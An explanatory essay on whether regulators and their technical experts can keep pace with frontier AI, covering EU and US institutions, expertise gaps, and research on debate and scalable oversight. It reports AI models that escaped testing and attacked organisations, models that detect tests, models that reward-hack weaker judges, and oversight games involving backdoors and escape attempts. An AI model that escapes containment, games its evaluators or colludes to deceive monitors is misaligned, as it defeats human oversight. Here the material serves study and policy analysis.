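# Whether regulators can keep up with advanced AI, and how much technical expertise they need

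## What keeping up with AI requires of a regulator

Frontier AI regulation is a young branch of technology law that covers the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer) began to apply in August 2025. California passed its law on the largest developers the same year, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All of these governments are regulating models that improve within months through laws that can take years to write and put into effect, and the companies they regulate hold much of the knowledge officials would need to judge the newest models.

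A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Laws usually identify such models by their *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, written as a power of ten such as 10^26. Compute is expensive, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. This helps explain why so few companies do it.

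Compute measures what went into a model. Researchers often describe what a model can do by its *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, reported that AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision) could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Newer models have since passed half an hour. A *capability jump* is a rise in what models can do that is large relative to the time a regulator needs to respond. The same improvement can therefore be a jump for a legislature that needs two years to amend a statute but routine for an agency that can reissue its guidance in a month.

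*Information asymmetry* means that a developer knows facts about its models that the regulator does not. Disclosure can in principle close this gap, but only if officials have the skill to understand what the company discloses. *Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, through pressure, careers, a shared outlook or dependence on the industry's information. Careers can have this effect because specialists move between the two sides. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how California should apply its law. By the time the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the study, one of its thirteen authors worked for the developer Anthropic and another for California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group had joined OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. These moves prove nothing about anyone's judgement, but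 a regulator that hires from this pool has to expect them.

### Three senses of keeping up

Keeping up with AI can mean that the text of the law still fits the technology, that the regulator's officials understand the current models, or that the state can act before harm occurs. Recent cases show that a government can do one of these and fail at another.

Even a regulator with expert advice can face disputes about what its law covers. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission had a panel of scientific experts to advise it on these incidents, but lawyers dispute whether the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI,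 covers models still in testing or only those already on the market. According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules during the test phase, but they become applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading may well be right, but it is broad and could provoke the first court fights between the Commission and the companies.

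The Commission's position that summer also shows that a regulator can have the power to examine models but limited capacity to learn from them. On 2 August it gained the right to demand access to frontier models, but the unit that would evaluate them had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Head count is a poor measure of skill, and 36 good people may understand a given model very well. They cannot study many models at once, though, which limits what the Commission can learn from its access.

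Keeping up also requires a regulator to act in time. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department invoked export controls against Anthropic on national-security grounds, and the company had to cut off access to its latest models. The government acted on a risk without waiting for an injury, but it used a law that Congress had written for other purposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) add in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that informal negotiations ended the restriction within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who regard such "presidential regulation" as less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

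The EU has the statute that Washington lacked, but it has moved more slowly. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect formal proceedings in December or January. But the Office's enforcement powers began only after the attack on Hugging Face, so it could not have used them to prevent the attack.

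Each way a regulator can fall behind has its own remedy. If a statute no longer fits the technology, broader wording or quicker amendment may help. If officials cannot follow a developer's test results, they need colleagues who can, and changing the statute will not help. A well-staffed agency with an up-to-date statute will still act too late if its powers begin only when a product reaches the market, or if nobody in charge is willing to use them.

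### Why the law tends to come late

The *pacing problem* is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) depicts it as an accelerating curve of technical progress above a straight line of institutional response. A law can also fall behind its own timetable for reasons other than the speed of the technology, which this picture omits. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment or that form part of medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The amending law attributes the delay to late technical standards and to governments' slowness in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models started on schedule, but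 the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later.

Faster lawmaking would not remove the difficulty that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is difficult and expensive. A parliament that could legislate overnight would still not know what to write in the early period. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, are an extreme case, because the period when they are easy to change may end on the day of release. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model.

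Policymakers now tend to speak of an *evidence dilemma*, the term used in Bengio and colleagues' report. AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while one that waits for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime. This closely resembles Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge worried that a technology would become hard to change, and the evidence dilemma adds the worry that a bad law will too, because people come to defend it and companies set up departments to comply with it.

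Waiting will give regulators better evidence about AI only if someone has a duty to produce it. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the evidence will accumulate by itself. Developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment.

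California's SB 53 attempts to create that duty. According to Ziosi, the law relies on frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it empowers public bodies to verify the companies' claims. This lets the state act early without fixing much technical detail in the statute. But verification requires officials or outside experts who can tell a sound claim from a weak one.

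### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

A regulator enforces binding rules. It can compel a company to hand over information and can punish a breach. A testing institute measures what models can do and reports the results, but it cannot order a company to change anything. An auditor checks whether a company meets a standard, which may be a statute or the company's own promises. Its authority comes from a contract or from a law that requires the company to hire an auditor. A single body can combine these roles. The US road-safety agency, for instance, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the safety standards. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasts this with AI, where Washington has largely left the industry to police itself.

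The EU AI Office is a regulator and, on paper, the strongest of the bodies that oversee frontier models. Through the Office, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models and publishes research on them. It has no power to regulate the companies that make them.

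Its American counterpart sits in the Commerce Department and cannot bind developers either. Until this autumn it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which matches a September order from President Trump telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". AP reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring it prominence and money. A testing institute has little besides its published findings to influence developers with, so it loses more influence than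 a regulator would when it stops publishing.

Other parts of the federal government also have a role in testing. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary scheme in June under which a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The order states that this part of it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders cannot easily settle the point because the White House has not released the framework it finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House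 framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The binding American rules come from the states. Under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, the biggest developers of frontier models must make their safety frameworks public and tell the state about any critical safety incident. In a safety framework, a company sets out which risks it tests for and what it does at each level of risk. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that soon Illinois will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will start to designate and oversee private organisations that verify AI risks.

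Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement that includes audits and third-party evaluations. Illinois requires companies by statute to hire an auditor, while the accord relies on the companies' promise, and AP notes that the administration has not explained how it will monitor whether they keep it.

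### Two questions of design

Anyone who drafts rules for these bodies has to decide how technical the rules should be. A precise rule, such as a threshold number of training operations, tells a company exactly where it stands and takes little judgement to apply. It can also go out of date when developers find another way to improve their models, and Bengio and colleagues report that gains now come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A broad duty, such as one to manage serious risks, lasts longer but is harder to interpret, so it needs more expert officials. The June executive order contains no technical threshold and leaves the number to a classified process, which can change quickly but which the public cannot check.

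The drafter must also decide how much developers should help write the rules. Developers know their models best, so a government that shuts them out may write rules for outdated technology, but one that relies on them may end up with rules that suit them. Late in 2026, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared privately with lawmakers. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, it would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. It would also have set the bar for blocking a dangerous model so high that critics doubted any official would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft. Much of the criticism came from people in the AI safety community who could understand what the bill would do, but they were able to read it only because it was leaked.

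## Testing the argument that fewer people will be able to oversee AI

Outsiders with the knowledge to criticise Anthropic's leaked bill may become scarcer as AI improves, which is one argument for giving developers a larger part in lawmaking. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Overseeing an AI system requires people who can judge what it does.
2. The number of people who can judge it falls as systems become more capable.
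3. Most of those who remain work for developers.
4. So the rules need more technical depth, and developers must help to write them.

The first two premises, about how many people can judge AI systems and who employs them, are factual. The third, that oversight requires such people, depends on what the overseer has to do. Even if all three are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a shortage of experts could also be a reason to write rules that need fewer of them, and a developer can inform lawmakers without drafting their laws.

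### How much an overseer has to understand

Some powers over AI need little technical understanding. A regulator can order a system shut down without knowing its internal architecture, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Rost rated six oversight arrangements against six requirements from political theory, one of which was the power to correct or halt a system. On that requirement, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, scored "strong" because it can order recalls. UK AISI, which has no such power, scored "failing".

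The power to halt an AI system is of little use to an official who cannot tell when to use it. Officials can halt a system without understanding what it is doing, but they need people who can judge it to decide when to intervene and to give reasons that the company, the courts and the public can examine.

Even these people do not need to be able to build the system. Aviation regulators approve aircraft that they could not design. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below 10^-5 per hour, and officials can hold manufacturers to that figure without design expertise. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the engineers whose work they inspect.

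These examples show that an overseer can know less than the maker. They are weaker evidence about AI, because aviation and nuclear regulators rely on established theory and on measurements they know how to interpret. AI regulators have no measurement equivalent to counting centrifuges. As Rost notes, a test can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A model that fails a hacking test today may pass it next month with better tools.

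### Missing information and missing ability

Rost gives two reasons why an overseer may fail to judge a system. The first is a lack of information, as with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if a law forced disclosure. The second is that the overseer may have all the information and still be unable to evaluate the system. The overseer then lacks what Rost calls *cognitive comparability*, the ability to independently evaluate what they oversee. More disclosure cannot fix this, and the gap between models and the overseer widens as models improve while the overseer's abilities stay roughly the same.

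Rost goes on to describe six forms of opacity, which differ in how far disclosure helps.

| Form | Why the overseer cannot see | Rost's example | Does disclosure solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner keeps the workings secret | Sentencing software | Yes |
| Complexity | Reviewers have too much to examine | The FDA's 1,250 devices | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal terms such as "fairness" into technical specifications | The EU AI Act | Partly |
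| Epistemic | AI has no counterpart to physical inspection | The IAEA as a model for AI | No |
| Adversarial | The model detects a test and changes its behaviour | UK AISI | No |
| Self-referential | The developer designs, runs and interprets its own oversight | Voluntary company commitments | No |

*Self-referential opacity* is a gap in institutions, though it is easy to mistake for a gap in ability. Rost's example is Anthropic's revision of its safety framework in May 2025, which outside observers described as a weakening. Those observers understood the change well enough to criticise it, but no outside body had the power to demand a justification. A legislature can create such a body. Only the gap in ability supports the claim that experts are running out.

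Rost's evidence for a widening gap is suggestive at best. The oversight of sentencing software was strained or failing on three of the six requirements, the FDA's on one, the EU AI Act's on three, UK AISI's on four and the companies' voluntary commitments on all six. Strain appears to rise with the systems' capability, but the most capable systems also had the weakest institutions, and Rost acknowledges that six cases cannot separate the two causes. All the ratings are also one person's judgement. The FDA regulates sophisticated devices but scored low for strain, which suggests that a well-designed institution can make up for at least part of the gap.

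### Whether fewer people can judge the systems

Models now outperform specialists on many hard tasks. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, published in July 2026, reports that human experts answer about 65% of the doctoral-level science questions in GPQA correctly, while the best GPT-4 result in late 2023 was 39% and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. It says the comparison is imperfect. A high score shows that a model answers better than most specialists, but it does not show that specialists, who wrote the answer key, cannot judge the answers.

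There is better evidence that people are running out of time to check AI's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues found that output in leading open-source AI projects had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code.

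Some staff at the developers describe the same problem. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and an Anthropic employee described days when everything broke and they had no idea what they had been doing. These are anecdotes that Bodkin and colleagues chose to support a proposal, so they cannot show how common the experience is. But they count against the assumption that the companies will always have the people who understand frontier AI. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. Under the company's definition, a person supervises this work and approves the result but does not have to understand it.

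A regulator with too much to read can hire more reviewers or examine a sample, but neither helps if nobody can follow the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose sampling. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the responsible staff to explain it without AI assistance, much as in a thesis defence. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. This method assumes that a competent person could still understand the work with effort.

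Overseers may also lose skill over time. The World Economic Forum article argues that people stay competent through practice, and that they lose this practice when an AI system takes over the work. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may stop noticing what a contract leaves out. This would happen even if models stopped improving, so it is separate from the claim that models are becoming too capable for their overseers.

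The evidence for loss of skill is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which software developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their grasp of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. This shows that people learn less with AI, which is worrying for the next generation of overseers, but it doesn't show that experienced people lose skills they already have. The World Economic Forum article also cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots had error rates of around 55%, even though they had the information they needed to catch the fault. Those pilots may have been fully skilled but trusted the machine too much.

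If skill does fade, an institution can counteract this. Pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, and the article recommends the same kind of practice for people who supervise AI. A testing institute could have its staff check some results by hand, though they would then check fewer results overall.

### Two kinds of expertise, and who has them

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do specialist work, such as training a frontier model. *Interactional expertise* is enough knowledge to question specialists and follow their answers, but not to do their work. An official who can ask why a developer left a test out, and notice when the reply is evasive, has interactional expertise.

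The claim that most experts work for developers is close to true of people with contributory expertise. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, so few people outside them have done it. Developers also attract experts from other fields. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that some mathematicians are leaving academia for companies such as OpenAI and Google or for start-ups. The World Economic Forum article says that the EU AI Office must draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. Neither source counts the larger group of people who could question a developer competently, which includes academics, former employees and staff at the testing institutes.

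Rost claims that interactional expertise "starts to run out" as systems become more capable, drawing on two philosophers. John Hardwig held that it is reasonable to rely on experts whose reasoning we cannot check, because other experts check it for us. Alvin Goldman listed signs that help an outsider choose which expert to trust, such as how well the expert answers rivals, whether other experts agree, how often the expert has been right and whether the expert has conflicts of interest. Rost argues that these signs fail for a frontier AI system, because it has no community of peers and its record comes largely from tests it can learn to game.

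This is a good reason not to treat a frontier model as an expert witness on its own safety. The argument is less persuasive when applied to the people who build the model. A regulator can still ask a rival's engineers or an academic about one developer's claims, and ask who gains if a claim is true. Interactional expertise stops being enough only when the specialists have no answers. The statements from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that this has begun to happen with some of their work. But if the developers do not understand a system either, their expertise is no reason to let them write the rules for it.

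### Checking a proof and producing one

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. People who could not solve a sudoku can still confirm that a completed one is correct. If AI safety worked the same way, a small group of less capable overseers could supervise much more capable systems.

Mathematics is a good place to look for this, and OpenAI provided an unusually large test on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

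A computer can do most of the checking for some of these results. Mathematicians can write a proof in the programming language Lean so that a computer can verify every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. For those results, nobody needs to follow the argument line by line to know that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

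Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Suppose a theorem is meant to describe how fluids behave, but its formal version mistakenly includes an assumption that no fluid satisfies. Lean would accept a correct proof of it, but the theorem wouldn't apply to any fluid. Wolfram Cloud's *AI for Mathematics* calls the human work of catching such errors *semantic review*. It requires a specialist in the field who can read the formal language, but that person needs to examine only the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

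Specialists need to read the arguments themselves for the remaining 58% or so of the main results, and the results span fields from number theory to mathematical physics. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out that major results typically take months or years of review. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published that February, had already said of another set of research problems that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

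On the first day, 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. That is a small share of the 722, but reviewers had hardly begun, so it can't be treated as an error rate.

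Experts may be unable to use a proof even when it is published in full. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote in The Conversation that a senior colleague had tried to read the manuscript on a problem he knew well and found it so unclear that he would have rejected it as a referee. Lee then asked the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination, according to 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). That reply does not show whether the proof is correct, because Lee had no more reason to trust this model than the one that wrote the proof. The colleague's difficulty may have come from poor writing, which OpenAI can fix and says it intends to.

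The release complicates the claim that checking a result is easier than producing it. Checking is usually easier when a human mathematician produces the result, but a model can produce one in a few hours of computation that takes a specialist months to review. Formal proof can make checking easier again. OpenAI had already shown this in August, when it published ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate for each (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Whether a few people can oversee a lot of AI work therefore depends partly on the form in which the developer delivers it.

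### Experiments in which weaker judges oversee stronger models

Most of what regulators need to check cannot be written in Lean, but AI might help them check it. John Nay and Troy Paredes, both of the company Norm Ai, suggest in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* that AI agents could help monitor other agents while people handle the hard decisions. Researchers study this idea as part of *scalable oversight*, which covers methods that let people judge work beyond their own ability, usually with help from AI.

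Giving a person an AI assistant does not always help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. It also describes people who anchored on a computer's risk score. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone.

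In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to improve oversight. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about a text that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges choose correct answers, and making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges further.

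That was encouraging, but Khan's judges mainly lacked information, which a debater could supply by quoting the text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can see the text too. A regulator who has all of a developer's records but cannot interpret them is in the same position as a judge who can see the text, which is the harder case for debate.

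A newer experiment comes closer to it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know about. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a mistaken view of the topic. In the basic version, participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When participants instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

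This contrast matters because a regulator who hears only from the developer is in much the same position as a participant with one adviser. Even with debate, people were still wrong about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best method combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Replacing the people with weaker AI judges gave mixed results. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation from their own tests on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge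 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it.

Debate can also help during training. A model trained on an AI judge's approval may learn to please the judge without being right, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems under a weaker judge. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as it learned to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The critic could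 write at most 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote at length and won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

These experiments test particular pairs of judges and models, whereas Engels and colleagues asked how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They set up four games in which one model tries to defeat oversight and another, the guard, tries to stop it. In Mafia, players must find the deceiver among them. In Debate, a judge must pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, the guard looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program, and in Wargames, it tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company.

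The researchers gave each model a rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the guard's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. A model's rating in a game can differ from its general ability. Engels and colleagues assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises with general ability, and levels off once more general ability brings no benefit. In Debate and Wargames, more capable guards did better, while more capable opponents hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, the attacker gained more from added capability than the guard did.

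They then calculated what would happen if people used a chain of models, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each step is easier because the gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Two steps with a 70% chance each give only 49% overall. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated success rates at a 400-point gap in general ability were:

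| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has clearly the highest success rate, but at 51.7% it is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. The rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

These numbers don't predict how well real oversight will work, because the models are now old, the researchers told them to behave deceptively, and the backdoors were often obvious to humans. The results are still useful because they show that the type of task matters as well as the size of the gap. A regulator would do better to choose forms of oversight in which added capability helps the checker more than the evader.

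### Why known answers are easier than regulatory questions

The debate experiments all used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, because they needed those answers to count how often the judge was right. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results of debate training, because they wanted to imitate a situation in which nobody has them. Regulators are usually in that situation. An official deciding whether a company's safeguards against cyberattacks are good enough cannot look up the answer, and part of the decision is how much risk the public should bear.

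Without known answers, it is also hard to notice when oversight has stopped working. Kenton and colleagues could see that their model was misleading the judge because its approval rose while its accuracy fell. A regulator without known answers would see only the rising approval. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge, but this too requires cases with known answers. They regard success outside such cases as a hypothesis that needs more work.

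Regulators can create some test cases with known answers by planting faults. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether the company's oversight catches it. A monitor that misses the planted sabotage is clearly inadequate, but even a monitor that catches it may miss a method nobody thought to plant, or fail when a model recognises the exercise as a test.

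Debate also depends on the debaters opposing each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. This is a particular concern if one developer supplies both debaters, since a regulator would then have no independent critic. There is little practical experience to draw on. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a frontier developer using these oversight methods in production.

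### From scarce experts to the content of the rules

Even if the pessimists are right that few outsiders can judge the newest models, it would not follow that the rules need more technical detail. Detailed technical rules need experts to write, apply and revise them, so they are a poor fit for a regulator that has few. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose rest on the requirement that the people responsible for a piece of work can explain it. Judging the explanation takes expertise, but the law would not have to specify how the model works. Nay and Paredes want agencies to hire AI engineers to work alongside their lawyers, which would give agencies technical expertise without settling how much technical detail the rules should contain.

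The case for letting developers help write the rules is stronger when only they know the relevant facts, such as which tests they ran before release or what their staff saw when an incident began. But regulators can get these facts by requiring developers to answer questions, without giving them a say in the wording, which they have an interest in shaping.

The mathematics release shows that outside experts can know what an AI company should disclose but lack the power to require it. OpenAI had formed an independent panel of mathematicians, which urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The mathematicians did not need to know how to train a frontier model to know what they would need to check its work. OpenAI published estimates of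 the computing power, but it did not name the model and, according to Scientific American, did not publish the prompts.

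## Deciding which oversight work needs technical experts

A shortage of experts holds back only the oversight work that needs them. Regulators do several jobs, and the table below gives the least expertise each one requires: *general knowledge*, which includes professional skill in law or administration; interactional expertise, which is enough to question specialists; or contributory expertise, which is enough to do their work. The ratings are judgements about what each job involves, and a reasonable person could place some of them one level higher or lower.

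| Job | Expertise needed | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the acceptable level of risk | General knowledge, with expert advice | Officials choose a limit that nobody can check, or developers choose it for them |
| Deciding who is covered | Interactional | A dangerous system escapes the rules, or harmless ones carry the burden |
| Keeping a register | General knowledge to run it, interactional to use it | Disclosures pile up and nobody notices the alarming one |
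| Reading safety frameworks | Interactional | A promise full of exceptions passes for a firm one |
| Designing tests | Contributory, in model testing and in the field at risk | The test measures something easy instead of the danger |
| Running tests | Contributory | Poor technique makes a capable model look harmless |
| Interpreting results | Interactional, plus statistics | Officials mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of safety |
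| Investigating incidents | Contributory for the technical cause, general knowledge for interviews and documents | The developer's own account goes unchallenged |
| Imposing penalties | General knowledge, with expert witnesses | The penalty fails in court or bears no relation to the fault |

Only testing and incident investigation need contributory expertise. Even in this work, much of the skill is in drawing out a model's capabilities, and people at testing institutes and universities also have that skill. Writers on AI governance disagree about how much of this expertise the government itself must have.

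### The case for experts inside government

Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that governments could not carry out their AI policies without more technical research and talent. They compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the state of AI research, and found that officials were relying on tools that did not exist. For example, the EU and the United States wanted developers to report large training runs, but could not verify whether a company was training a large model. Both also required tests of what models could do, but nobody had designed tests for many of the risks. The Trump administration has since repealed the American executive order they studied.

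Their argument about people does not depend on that order. They wrote that governments need experts to set priorities, turn those priorities into rules and enforce the rules. As an example of failure, they cite the Boeing 737, which regulators grounded after two crashes. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of its flight-control software, so the software passed as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny. On the job list, this mistake falls under deciding what the strictest rules cover. Such mistakes are especially serious because nobody later tests a system that has already been classed as low-risk.

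The Boeing case also shows that hiring experts is not enough. The agency already employed engineers, and Reuel and colleagues list scarce resources and industry pressure among the causes. Experts are of little use without the time to study a particular system and the backing to delay it.

Governments also struggle to recruit technical experts. Reuel and colleagues cite figures from 2017 in which fewer than 1% of new American PhDs in AI went into government and over 65% joined companies. They warn that standards bodies, which regulators might turn to instead, get most of their knowledge from the industry.

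The case for in-house experts is strongest for testing, classification and enforcement. It is weaker for keeping a register, which is mostly administration, and for deciding how much risk to accept. Reuel and colleagues concede that governing AI involves choices about values that technical research cannot settle.

### Registration, liability and insurance

A government might instead start with measures that need less expertise. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, agrees that officials know too little about AI but doubts that hiring alone will fix this, because most of the knowledge is inside private companies. She wants governments to build *legal infrastructure*, meaning the institutions and processes that let a state make rules and apply them. Governments already register cars, pesticides and companies, and she would add frontier models, an idea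 she first proposed with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. It would work as follows:

1. The law sets a size threshold just above the largest existing model and raises it over time. The threshold marks the point where the government's knowledge runs out, which may not be where danger begins.
2. A developer that wants to deploy a model above the threshold registers it. The developer discloses the model's size, training compute and data, the tests it has run, and what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks. The model does not have to pass any test.
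3. The government keeps the disclosures confidential, much as it does with tax returns, and penalises developers for fraud or omissions.
4. Expert staff at the registry compare what all the developers have disclosed and work out whether further rules are needed.
5. Commercial buyers must check that a model is registered and face penalties if they don't. Foreign developers then have to register too if they want customers.
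6. If a serious risk emerges, the government suspends the registration, and buyers have to stop using the model.

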